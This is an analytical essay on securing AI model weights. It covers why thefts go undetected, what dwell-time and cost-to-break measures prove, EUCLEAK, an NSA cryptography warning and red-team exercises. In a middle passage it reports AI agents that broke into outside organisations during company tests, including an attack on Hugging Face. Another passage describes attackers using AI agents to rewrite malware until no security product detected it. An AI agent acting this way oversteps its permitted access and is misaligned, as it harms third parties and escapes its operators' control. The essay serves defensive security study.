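A state that steals model weights has good reasons to keep quiet. If the developer found out, it could not get the copy back, but it could close the route the thieves had used, which they will probably want to use again for next year's model. A state that wants the model for research, the motive that Thiergart and colleagues describe, can also run it in its own data centre for years without showing it to anyone. A criminal gang that wants a ransom, by contrast, has to tell the victim. Any count of past thefts includes only those that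 somebody noticed, so the ones it omits are more likely to be the work of states.

### Three intrusions and who noticed them

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, known as Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concludes that an employee stole the data in spring 2016 and that the agency didn't realise it until the announcement about a year later. If the employee had stolen the data for a foreign state that kept it secret, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on the systems that the CIA's mission units managed themselves.

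The task force could not determine how much the employee had taken because nobody was monitoring what users did on that network. Its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. It judged, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder that held the finished versions of the tools, partly because the folder was several terabytes in size and so harder to export. That is mildly encouraging for anyone guarding weights of a similar size. The other reason was that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools although the folder contained newer ones. Investigators would not have had that clue if the files had gone to a state that published nothing.

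The CIA had certified and accredited the network, which met every agency requirement at the time of the theft. Yet users shared administrators' passwords, and nothing effective stopped them from copying data to removable drives. Outsiders know about these findings because part of the task force's report became evidence in a court case, according to *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden.

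Microsoft learned of a 2023 breach of its email service from a customer. In May and June of that year, a hacking group with links to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reports that the group used a signing key Microsoft had created in 2016. Anyone holding such a key can issue digital passes that the email system accepts as genuine. The State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June, and the next day it received alerts from a rule that its own staff had written. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service, and it had raised false alarms before. Microsoft did not work out until 26 June that the intruders were signing their own passes.

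Nobody knows when the group stole the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, and nine months later it still didn't know how or when the theft had happened. It suspected a link to the same group's intrusion between April and August 2021 but had no specific evidence. If the suspicion is right, the group had the key for about two years before anyone noticed. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys. In September 2023 Microsoft published a probable explanation of the theft, soon realised it was inaccurate, and corrected it in March 2024.

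So the investigators saw the key being used but never saw its theft. A signing key is useless until its holder presents a pass to Microsoft's servers, which may log it. But a thief with stolen weights can run them on other machines and never contact the developer again. Other things being equal, a developer should therefore expect to notice stolen weights less often than a company like Microsoft notices stolen keys.

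The longest of these intrusions was by a Chinese state group that US agencies call Volt Typhoon. On 7 February 2024 the agencies warned that it had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory led by the US civilian cyber-defence agency, reports signs that the group had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The agencies learned this from their work at compromised organisations and from security companies. The group used valid accounts and tools already on the victims' machines, and deleted selected log entries. In some cases it may also have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours.

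AI developers differ from some of these victims, which were small organisations with limited security. Volt Typhoon also did very little once inside, and the agencies believe this was because it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. A thief who wants weights has to move terabytes, and is more likely to be discovered while doing so. But the thief could spend years preparing just as quietly, and would need to move the weights only once.

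### Why typical detection times look short

Security companies measure these delays as dwell time, the number of days an attacker spends in a victim's systems before detection. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, publishes the best-known figures. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. The security news site Fixed Intel gives 146 days for 2015, so detection seems to have become much faster over the decade.

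The two-week median time to discovery covers every kind of attacker. For cyber espionage alone, the median was 122 days. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers place on equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, lasted 393 days on average. Some of the quick discoveries happened because the attackers wanted to be discovered. They told the victim themselves in 14 percent of all Mandiant's cases and 44 percent of the ransomware cases. The victim's staff found the first evidence in 52 percent of all cases, and outsiders reported it in the remaining 34 percent.

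Investigators can calculate a dwell time only for an intrusion that somebody has discovered, so the median leaves out attackers who are still inside undetected and those who left unnoticed. The median can even fall because defenders have become worse at finding intruders. Suppose defenders discover nine intrusions after 3, 5, 8, 11, 14, 60, 122, 200 and 393 days, for a median of 14 days. If they then lose the ability to find the four longest, the median drops to 8 days.

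Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. There may have been more of these long intrusions in 2025, which would be bad news, or investigators may have found a larger share of them, which would be good news. The median would rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which happened.

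Late discovery also makes it harder to learn what the intruder took. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that victims of such long intrusions who follow the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days cannot see how the attacker got in or how far the intrusion reached. In the Microsoft case, the usual period was 30 days. The Board heard that, because of this, the intrusion might have begun before 15 May, the start date Microsoft had published. A developer that discovered an intruder after a year might still not know whether its weights had been copied.

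### What a quiet year is worth

A year without a detected theft is some evidence that nobody stole the weights, but its strength depends on how likely the developer was to notice a theft. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a theft during the year and a 20 percent chance that the developer would notice a theft if one happened. Among 1,000 such developers, 300 would have their weights stolen, and 240 of those wouldn't notice. The other 700 would have no theft, so 940 would report none, and about 26 percent of those reports would be wrong. A year without a detected theft therefore lowers the evaluator's estimate only from 30 to about 26 percent.

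Suppose thieves copy the weights of 300 out of 1,000 developers, and 90 percent of the victims notice. The other 30 victims are among the 730 developers reporting a quiet year, so the estimated chance that one of those developers was robbed is about 4 percent, down from 30 percent. In general, if p is the chance of a theft and d is the chance that the developer would notice one, the estimate after a quiet year is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). The table keeps p at 30 percent, an invented figure.

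| Chance that the developer would notice a theft | Estimated chance of theft after a quiet year |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The developer also has to detect a theft before the evaluator asks. Suppose it detects every theft exactly 122 days later, the median for espionage in Mandiant's cases. On 31 December, any theft from the last third of the year is still undetected, so a year with no detected thefts lowers the estimated chance of theft only from 30 percent to about 13 percent. If detection takes 393 days, the developer can't yet have noticed any of that year's thefts, and the estimate stays at 30 percent. An evaluator who waited another twelve months would know about nearly all of them, but a one-year certificate would have expired by then.

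A long clean record can be weak evidence that no one has stolen a developer's weights. Suppose the chance of a theft is 30 percent each year, independently of other years, and the developer notices 20 percent of thefts. The chance of at least one theft in five years is about 83 percent, and it falls only to about 77 percent if the developer has noticed nothing in that time. If the developer notices 90 percent of thefts, the same record lowers the chance to about 19 percent.

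These examples use one chance of detection for every thief, though the most capable thieves are probably the hardest to notice. Suppose the 30 percent consists of a 20 percent chance of theft by criminals, whom the developer would notice nine times in ten, and a 10 percent chance of theft by a state, which it would notice one time in ten. After a quiet year, the chance of theft by criminals falls to 2.5 percent, but the chance of theft by a state rises slightly, to 11 percent, because nearly ruling out the criminals makes the remaining possibilities more likely. A clean record could therefore support an SL3 certificate without supporting an SL5 certificate.

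### The public record on stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. A theft enters that record only if someone notices it, confirms it and makes it public. If developers notice half of all thefts and half of those become public, outsiders hear about only 25 percent. An outsider who put the chance of a theft in a given year at 30 percent would then lower it to 24 percent after hearing of none. The review also reports that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and that leading AI companies have suffered other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted don't contradict the review's finding, because weights can leak without a theft.

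Little had changed by the end of September 2026. Alper reported in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, had written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Alper wrote that few alleged thefts of weights were known, compared with many reports of distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Even complete replies would cover only the attempts that the companies had noticed.

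The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese models on 20 November. One of its five main findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. None of the five headings mentions stolen weights, although the report has a classified annex.

Distillation also makes a theft harder to recognise. If a rival's new model resembles an American one, distillation could explain the resemblance, and the developer may have records of the rival's requests to support that explanation. Those records don't rule out theft, because a company that has stolen the weights has good reason to keep sending its ordinary requests. An investigator who can only put questions to the rival's model would struggle to tell whether the rival had used distillation, theft or both. If the rival keeps the stolen model for internal research, the investigator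 can't question it at all.

Incidents with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) provide some evidence of how quickly developers notice trouble. Alper reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said their agents had broken into outside systems and that Google and Meta had described similar behaviour. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). At least three months passed between the earliest of those tests and the disclosure, though the company may have spent some of that time investigating.

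OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The delay was short by the standards of espionage, but the victim again noticed first.

These intruders were the companies' own products, in tests the companies had set up, so the companies were better placed to notice them than to notice a foreign intelligence service. But the companies probably watch their stored weights more closely than they watched the tests, so the delays are only a rough guide to how long a theft would stay hidden.

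### Testing the silence

A developer can try to detect theft by planting records that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as a folder of fake weights or a password that opens nothing, and raising an alarm whenever someone uses one. Real activity logs contain a lot of innocent behaviour, which is why the State Department's rule had raised false alarms. An alarm from a planted file would usually be genuine, because hardly anyone would open it innocently.

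Decoy files catch only people who can't tell them from real ones. The staff who created them, and any employees they have told, know which are fake. Volt Typhoon studied its victims extensively before and after breaking in, and a group that patient could identify the real weights by watching which files the developer's machines load to run the model. An untouched decoy is therefore only weak evidence that a careful thief hasn't copied the weights, though it is good evidence that a hurried one hasn't.

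The developer can also measure its own chance of noticing a theft. Suppose it asks a trusted team to copy dummy weights out of the building 20 times without warning the security staff, and the staff notice every time. By the formula for a run of trials without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the staff would miss no more than about 14 percent of such attempts. With the same 30 percent starting estimate, a quiet year would then leave about a 6 percent chance of theft. This is a large improvement on 26 percent, and any developer could afford the drills. But the figure holds only for thieves who work like the trusted team, and a top-tier attacker would use routes that the team doesn't know. Organisations can also fail such drills, as one did when a CISA red team went unnoticed inside its network.

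Logs that an outside party keeps are harder for an intruder to alter. Mandiant recommends that organisations send logs to a central store immediately, keep them much longer than 90 days, and raise an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. To help detect copying of weights, the company that operates a data centre's network connection could keep its own count of the data leaving the building. The developer's staff could not change that count, and an evaluator could compare it with the developer's figures.

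Outside logs still have gaps. A terabyte that leaves in one night is much easier to spot in a data count than a terabyte that leaves over 393 days at about 2.5 gigabytes a day, so the SL5 draft's cap on total bandwidth also matters. A count of network traffic also misses a disk in somebody's bag, as the CIA's experience with removable drives suggests. Someone also has to look at the log. The State Department had paid for the log that revealed the Microsoft intrusion and written its own rule to search it, while other victims had to wait for Microsoft to tell them.

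Intelligence services might discover that a rival has a stolen copy of a model even if the developer noticed nothing. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, by Shepard and Eastland, reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the US government had evidence that the Chinese company Moonshot had improperly accessed American models to build its latest one. He was referring to distillation, but a government that can learn how a rival built its model might also learn that the rival has stolen weights.

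An intelligence service could raise the chance of detection considerably. If the developer would notice 20 percent of thefts and the service would independently learn of 50 percent, at least one of them would detect 60 percent, and a quiet year would lower the estimated probability of a theft from 30 percent to about 15 percent. But the developer hears about the theft only if the service is willing to tell it, and a warning might reveal to the rival that the service has a source inside. An evaluator without a security clearance would find it even harder to learn whether the service had looked and found nothing or had never looked. Even when a government announces such evidence, the accused country can dispute it. China has rejected claims that its developers used distillation unfairly, and an outsider who has not seen the evidence has to decide which government to believe.

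## Can security be measured by what a break-in would cost the attacker?

Since a theft can stay secret, an evaluator might do better to estimate in advance what one would cost the attacker. The evaluator would then claim that a system costs at least X to break, where X is more than the target is worth to the attacker, instead of calling the system "secure". This claim can be measured in a unit, and a cheaper break-in would refute it. It also seems to suit RAND's attacker classes, each of which has a budget.

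The cost of a break-in deters attackers only if it exceeds what the model's weights are worth to them. A company that wanted the weights only to avoid training its own model would spend less than the training would cost. A government that expected the model to decide a scientific or military race might set no limit. An evaluator can estimate the cost of a break-in by studying the defences, but only the attacker knows what the weights are worth to them.

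### Minutes, bits and points

Safe makers already sell protection by this kind of measure. UL, an American product-safety testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand attack. Its current rules are in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011). A TL-15 or TL-30 safe resists tools for 15 or 30 minutes, and a TRTL-30 safe resists cutting torches as well. The highest class listed in UL (2009) is TXTL-60X6, for safes that also resist explosives.

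The ratings are credible because the testers know more than most burglars. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, they have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test to see how it works. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so planning and rest don't count. A safe earns the TL-30 label if the testers can't open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face in 30 minutes. Two people carry out each TL test, according to *UL Rated Safes*, a guide from another vendor, American Security Safes.

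Rating safes in minutes is useful because a burglar's time is limited. If guards arrive ten minutes after an alarm, the owner can check whether the safe is rated to hold out that long. An AI developer can make the same comparison only if the theft sets off an alarm, and a state that avoids detection can work for years to copy the model's weights.

The basic TL-30 test covers only the door and front face. Anyone worried about a burglar cutting through the back needs a TL-30X6 safe, which testers attack on all six sides.

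Cryptographers measure the work needed to break an encryption method in bits. A rating of 128 bits means about 2^128 basic operations, and each extra bit doubles the work. Until recently, that was the rating for P-256, a mathematical curve that much of the internet uses to agree on secret keys and check signatures. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years to do that much work. Nobody can test such a rating by running the attack to the end, so cryptographers look for faster attacks and base the rating on the fastest one they know. The rating is therefore an upper limit on the work an attacker needs, and a new discovery can only lower it.

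The Common Criteria, the scheme under which Spain certified SolarWinds' Orion, use a points table to rate "attack potential". Evaluators score an attack on how long it takes, how expert the attackers must be, how much they must know about the product, how much access they need and what equipment they use, with harder attacks earning more points. They try to break the product, add up the points for each attack that works, and fail the product if any total is too low for the level sought.

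Suppose the lowest-scoring working attack on a chip gets 5 points for time, 8 for expertise, 4 for inside knowledge, 3 for access and 8 for equipment (all invented numbers). The total is 28, so the chip passes if the required score is 25 and fails if it is 30. A points table can include things that are hard to price, such as a confidential design document. But the total covers only attacks that the evaluators thought of, which was also Herley's objection to certifying a list of goals.

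### Letting a market set the price

Most software has no equivalent of the testers who rate safes or the mathematics used to assess ciphers, so its makers need another way to measure the cost of a break-in. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed using the market. It defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. Schechter preferred this measure to counting security features, because competitors quickly copy each other's features and may make their products worse by adding them in a hurry.

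An upper limit on the cost of a break-in is easy to get. If a company offers $50,000 for a working break-in to a rival's product and somebody delivers one, a criminal could have bought the same break-in for that price, so the product costs at most $50,000 to break. A trusted third party would confirm the sale without telling the rival what the flaw was.

Finding a lower limit on the cost of a break-in takes longer. The company offers a reward for every flaw in its own product and repairs each reported flaw until the reports stop. Schechter argued that anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would do so and collect, so the product must cost at least that much to break. To avoid overpaying, the company can start with a low reward and raise it. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply risks losing the reward by waiting for a much better offer, because somebody else may report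 the flaw first.

The encryption company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 to anyone who broke its keys. Schechter thought the offer set a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking them, and may have helped persuade the industry to adopt RSA's method over others with more rigorous foundations.

Many companies now pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws. A paid bounty is good evidence that a system was cheap to break, but an unclaimed one is much weaker evidence that it is expensive to break. Suppose a developer offers $10 million to anyone who copies a dummy file from the machines that hold its model weights, and nobody succeeds in a year. The people who tried could not legally bribe an employee or break into a supplier, as a state could. A state that already had a way in would also have saved it for stealing the real weights.

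Competition weakens the lower limit even if every hunter is honest. Suppose ten equally good teams are after the $10 million and only the first to succeed is paid. If all ten compete, each has a one in ten chance of winning, so it shouldn't spend more than $1 million. If the break-in takes $4 million of work, a team will attempt it only if it expects most of the others to stay out. The reward could easily go unclaimed even though the system costs only $4 million to break.

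Schechter also assumed that someone who finds a flaw either reports it or sells it to a criminal, and will report it if the reward is higher. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker didn't have to choose, and these small rewards added to their criminal income without replacing it.

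Some brokers buy exploits to resell to governments, in a market similar to the one Schechter wanted, but their advertised prices depend on demand as well as difficulty. An exploit for a popular phone can fetch more than one for obscure server software that is harder to break, because more agencies want it. An advertised price also doesn't show that anyone sold at that price. An exploit usually covers only one step of a theft, since the thief still has to find the weights and get terabytes of data out.

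### The cheapest way in

The cost of one route into a system is the total cost of its steps, and the cost of breaking the system is the cost of its cheapest route. If stealing a developer's weights would cost $20 million through flaws in its software, $5 million by tampering with its hardware and $3 million through an insider, then the cost of breaking the system is $3 million. The figures in the table are invented.

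| Situation | Software | Hardware | Insider | Cost of the cheapest route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $20 million | $5 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Software made twice as hard | $40 million | $5 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Insider made four times as hard | $20 million | $5 million | $12 million | $5 million |
| Hardware and insider both raised to match software | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

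Doubling the cost of breaking in through software doesn't make theft more expensive if the thief has a cheaper way in. Bug bounties are better at measuring the cost of software attacks than of other kinds, so a developer could publish an impressive and accurate figure that has no bearing on what a thief would pay.

If the evaluator leaves out a route, the estimate may be too high but not too low. An unlisted supplier who could deliver the weights for $1 million would lower the true cost to that amount, while an unlisted route costing $50 million would make no difference if a listed route were cheaper. Even if every individual figure is right, a list of routes gives only an upper limit on the cost of a theft, and certification requires a lower limit.

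Uncertainty about the figures also tends to make the reported cost too high. Suppose each of ten routes is equally likely, independently of the others, to cost $1 million or $19 million. The best guess for each is $10 million, so the evaluator reports $10 million as the cost of the cheapest. But the chance that at least one route costs only $1 million is 99.9 percent. An attacker who can find out which routes are cheap will almost certainly pay a tenth of the reported figure.

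The figures are also based on an attacker who starts from nothing. Schechter's definition includes the cost of discovering a flaw, but a state pays that only once. If it spends $20 million on an exploit for widely used software and then attacks 20 organisations with it, the average cost is $1 million each. For the next victim, the only costs are the operators' time and the risk of losing the exploit. If each use carries a 5 percent chance that a defender notices the exploit and the software's maker fixes the flaw, the expected loss is about $1 million. Flaws often stay secret for years, so a state may well have bought what it needs before the developer trained the model.

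Schechter suggested that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break could protect $100, as long as the thief couldn't spread that cost over ten or more thefts. Intelligence services routinely spread their costs in this way.

### Eighty evaluations of the same chip

The Common Criteria have long been used to evaluate security chips, the small processors that keep secret keys in bank cards, passports and login tokens. Roche notes in *EUCLEAK* that the German company Infineon marketed its SLE 78 chip as suitable for certification up to level EAL6+. The highest level is EAL7.

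Thomas Roche and colleagues at the security firm NinjaLab found that when a chip running Infineon's software produced a digital signature, the time it took over one step (a modular inversion) depended on a secret number. A probe held near the chip could pick up these timing differences from its electromagnetic emissions. With enough measurements, the team could recover the secret key and clone the token.

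The researchers first worked out how the software behaved on a more open product built around a similar chip, then attacked a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the highest-level Common Criteria evaluations.

The chip's 80 evaluations are weaker evidence that it was expensive to break than they may seem. If each evaluation had the same independent chance of spotting this flaw, and all 80 missed it, the zero-failure formula puts the upper limit on that chance at under 4 percent. That estimate is harsher than the scheme deserves, since EUCLEAK became famous because evaluators missed it, while the flaws they catch are fixed quietly. The evaluations were probably not independent either, in which case later passes added very little evidence to the first.

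NinjaLab had already cloned Google's Titan security key in 2021 through a leak in a chip from another manufacturer, NXP, so it was reasonable to expect someone to try the same type of attack on Infineon's chips. If evaluators had put a date on their estimate of what an attack would cost, they could have treated the Titan attack as a reason to review it.

After the disclosure, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had to recertify some products, which met the criteria only with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Publishing the flaw therefore led to a correction within the scheme, but it also made the attack easier for everyone else. Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that in late 2024 a client asked the consultancy NCC Group to reproduce it. The work was still delicate, but NCC Group's engineers knew that there was a leak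 and where to look for it.

EUCLEAK requires physical access to the token, so an ordinary criminal on another continent couldn't use it. It matters more to an AI developer whose staff log in with hardware keys. The work factor of the keys' elliptic-curve signatures, 2^128 operations, was the same before and after EUCLEAK, but anyone with the probe and the token could avoid that work.

### A warning about the mathematics

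On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) cast doubt on the work factors as well, when it warned about AI companies' discoveries. In a press release reproduced in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026), the agency told operators of classified systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In a milder joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said they had found no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither document named a broken algorithm.

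Specialists tried to work out which one it was. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) noticed that the agency had asked operators to look for elliptic curves smaller than P-384, while accepting P-384 and RSA, another widely used method, as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Interpreting the phrase "immediate and widespread", he also suggested that the attack might be barely practical, so few organisations could afford it yet.

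Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. He would have expected the same list with or without a new attack, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with large keys. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that Schneier later heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256 was broken in the cryptographers' sense, meaning that an attack is much faster than expected, though perhaps still too expensive for anyone to run. Other experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

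Public research doesn't settle the matter either. In late October, researchers at Bochum and elsewhere posted a preprint describing a faster attack on elliptic curves in general, according to Root.cz's Slovak-language report *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The report gives the attack's expected time on a b-bit curve as 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), where the O stands for an unstated constant multiplier in the exponent. Nobody has reviewed the result, and the researchers give no estimate for P-256.

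The published formula doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, and the attack's running time depends heavily on it. For b = 256, using logarithms to base 2, b/(log b)^(1/4) is about 152. If the constant were 1, the attack would take about 2^152 operations, more than the old method's 2^128. If it were one half, the attack would take about 2^76, and the machine that needed 11 trillion years would finish in less than a day.

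Experts had studied this cost measure for decades and understood it better than the others, but by 4 December outsiders could no longer put a number on it. The figure changed, or may have changed, because somebody learned something, not because anyone had altered the systems that used P-256. Cryptographers have coped well with gradual change. According to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*, the minimum size of RSA keys on the web rose from 512 bits in the early days to 1,024 in 2012 and 2,048 in 2014. A certificate with an expiry date and a safety margin can handle a gradual decline in the cost of an attack, but not a sudden fall that the public hears about only in hints.

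Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was not told what the discoveries were. Its engineers assumed that well-resourced states could now break at least one widely used method, which they called an "immediate but narrow threat" to high-value targets. An AI developer's weights are such a target. Eavesdroppers can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once they are able to, as the NSA release warned. If a developer sent weights between data centres last year and protected them only with a 256-bit curve, their security depends on the cost of breaking that curve at any time while the weights are still worth having.

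Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, which only people with access to classified information can confirm or rule out. If it did know, every public estimate of the cost of breaking P-256 was too high for the NSA, and the public could not have known. A published work factor is the cost to an attacker who knows only what has been published, and RAND defines its top-tier attackers as years ahead of public knowledge.

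The companies that make such discoveries must also protect them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that a code-breaking method found by an AI laboratory is itself a target for theft. A thief would need to steal only a short file, which would lower the cost of attacking everyone who still used the old encryption.

### When attackers need fewer people

AI also cuts the cost of attacks that need no new mathematics. In its September threat report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic concludes that AI "has collapsed the labor and tooling gap" that used to separate state-backed operations from individuals. One group, whose behaviour is consistent with Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rewrite it until nothing detected it. A new detection rule used to set attackers back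 by weeks, but Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

Criminals did similar things. An intruder at one company went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. In another operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Attackers also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it against other organisations for roughly three weeks, so they did not pay for the computing themselves.

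Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. The cases also don't show what the same attackers would have spent without AI. Taking hotel WiFi credentials or customer databases is easier than getting terabytes of weights out of a guarded data centre. But the attackers were using ordinary Claude models, and apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest ones. AI's effect on attackers' costs is likely to grow as better models reach more people, and no company can cut off attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines.

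Figures from the earlier table show how this could change an estimate. Suppose 90 percent of the $20 million software route is skilled labour and AI cuts the cost of that labour by 95 percent. The route now costs $2.9 million, just under the $3 million for an insider. It has become the cheapest route, so it now sets the estimated cost of a theft. The costs of the other two routes would fall less, because an AI agent can draft a recruiter's messages but can't make a bribe much smaller.

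A certificate would have to allow for the decline. If the cost of an attack halves every six months (again an invented rate), a developer that needs $10 million of resistance on the last day of a twelve-month certificate must show $40 million on the first. Points under the Common Criteria would fall too, because a task that once earned points for several experts and a month of work might earn almost none once a beginner with an AI agent can do it in a day.

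### What a dated estimate can support

A useful estimate would state the attack routes, the date, the attacker's starting access and how the routes were tested. In an invented example, an evaluator reports that on 1 December a team with no inside help spent $400,000 to reach Developer X's weight storage through a supplier's maintenance account. A second team spent $2 million attacking the developer's own software and failed. The evaluator did not test insiders, but experts guessed that recruiting one would cost between $500,000 and $10 million.

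The report proves that breaking into the system costs no more than about $400,000, at least until the developer closes that account. It gives no lower limit, but the developer learns from it which route to work on next. If the evaluator repeats the tests every six months with current tools, the developer also learns whether its defences are improving faster than attacks are getting cheaper, which makes the testing worth paying for even if it doesn't lead to a certificate.

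A cost estimate can support a stronger claim against thieves who want money. If every tested route costs well over what a criminal gang could sell the weights for, the gang will probably choose another target. An undiscovered cheap route also matters less, because the gang may never look for it. An evaluator could even hire a team to attempt the theft with the whole OC3 budget. A cost figure is therefore a reasonable part of the evidence at SL3.

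At OC5 the comparison fails on both sides. RAND gives these operations budgets of up to $1 billion, so under this metric an SL5 certificate would require every route to cost the attacker more than that, including recruiting an insider. It is hard to imagine an employee who would hold out for a billion-dollar bribe, and a state could use threats that cost it almost nothing. The developer would therefore have to make a recruited employee useless to the attacker, as two-person rules try to do. Schechter's lower limit would require the developer to offer a reward of $1 billion and be able to pay it.

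Dollars are also a poor measure because a top-tier attacker is limited by its supply of experienced specialists, the secret flaws it can spare, and its government's tolerance for being caught, rather than by money. RAND estimates that leading states can mount only a handful of top-tier operations a year, so a better measure may be how many of those operations a theft would use up. A developer would be much safer if stealing from it took two operations rather than a tenth of one. But only the attacker knows how many operations it can mount and what else it wants to use them for.

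A low figure is still enough to rule out SL5. If a hired team reaches the weights for $2 million, the developer is not at that level, even if no one knows which secret flaws a state could exploit.

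## What does it prove when a red team fails, or succeeds?

A red team attacks an organisation as a real adversary would, but with the organisation's permission. Its results are the closest thing to outcome-based assurance that a developer can buy. When a hired team gives up after three months without reaching the weights, the developer would like to claim that it is at SL5. But a red team's success and its failure differ greatly in how much they prove.

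### From scope to retest

Before an exercise, the client and the red team agree on a goal, such as copying a dummy file from the servers that hold the weights, and on which buildings, networks and people the team may attack. They also agree on what the team starts with, which may be only the company's name or, in an assumed-breach test, an employee's login. Written rules of engagement forbid certain methods, such as threatening staff or disrupting systems that customers are using. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends these formal rules for AI red teams, which are newer and often lack them.

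A few people at the client know about the exercise, so that somebody can tell the team from a real intruder. The client may not tell its security staff, if it also wants to learn whether they would notice. The team works for a few days to several months, then reports which routes it tried, which worked and what the staff saw. The client repairs the weaknesses, and the team comes back to check the repairs.

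Each of these choices affects the result. A client that allows two weeks and forbids the team to phone employees is more likely to get a reassuring report than one that allows six months and any lawful tactic. Anyone who reads that a company "passed a red-team exercise" needs to know the terms of the agreement to interpret that result.

### How far a success carries

When a red team succeeds, it proves that a route into the system existed that day. The proof doesn't depend on estimates of a foreign state's budget or of how many secret flaws it knows. It also applies to stronger attackers, since a state can do whatever a few consultants can do with public tools. When a red team fails, the result applies at most to attackers who are no stronger than the team and would accept the same rules.

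In 2023 CISA ran an exercise called SILENTSHIELD against a large, unnamed federal agency. Its team spent five months imitating a state's hackers without telling the security staff, then three months working with those staff to improve their defences.

The team got in by two routes. The first was a web server with a known flaw that the agency had failed to patch for three months. The team promptly told its contacts about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the fix. The second was a phishing message that one employee opened. The team used that employee's computer to find a file of passwords for several privileged accounts, which a former colleague had left on an open network drive. Two of those passwords were more than eight years old. The team gained control of the agency's whole Windows network, and from there it reached a machine at a partner organisation.

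A fault in one of the red team's tools produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's software did not flag it as abnormal. At that rate, copying out a terabyte of model weights would take 125 afternoons.

CISA slightly overstates the case when it says in its summary that the team went undetected for the whole first phase. The agency's security software caught and quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not review its alerts every day. System administrators also spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour without telling the security staff. The red team saw them investigating, so it reinstalled its software elsewhere.

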